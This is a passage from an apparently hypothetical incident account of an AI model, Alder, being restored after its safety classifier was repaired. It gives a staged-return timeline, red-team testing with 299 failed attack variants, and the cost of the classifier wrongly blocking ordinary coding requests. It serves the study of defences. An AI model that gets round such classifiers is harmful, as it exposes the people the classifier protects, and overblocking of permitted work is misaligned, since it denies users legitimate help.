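| 18–23 March | Outside testers try 299 new variants without success. The classifier wrongly blocks 250 of 10,000 ordinary coding requests, up from 100 |
| 24 March | The chief executive and a safety lead who did not work on the repair approve the return, starting with vetted users |
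| 25 March | A random 5% of other customers get Alder back |
| 29–31 March | All direct customers follow, then the clouds |
| 30 April | Deadline for reducing the wrongful blocks |

The 20 minutes between the first phone calls and the switch give hospitals time to start their fallback, but also give an attacker 20 more minutes. If an attack is in progress, the developer should switch first and phone afterwards.

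As in the cyber tests, a persistent attacker might still succeed even though all 299 variants failed. The trial with 5% of customers mainly tests the effect on ordinary work, since a careful attacker may wait for the full return. If one of the 299 variants had worked, the engineers would have had to rework the classifier and the testers would have needed a new set of variants. If no repair had passed by the end of April, the developer should probably have announced a withdrawal, so that customers could stop waiting and move to another model.
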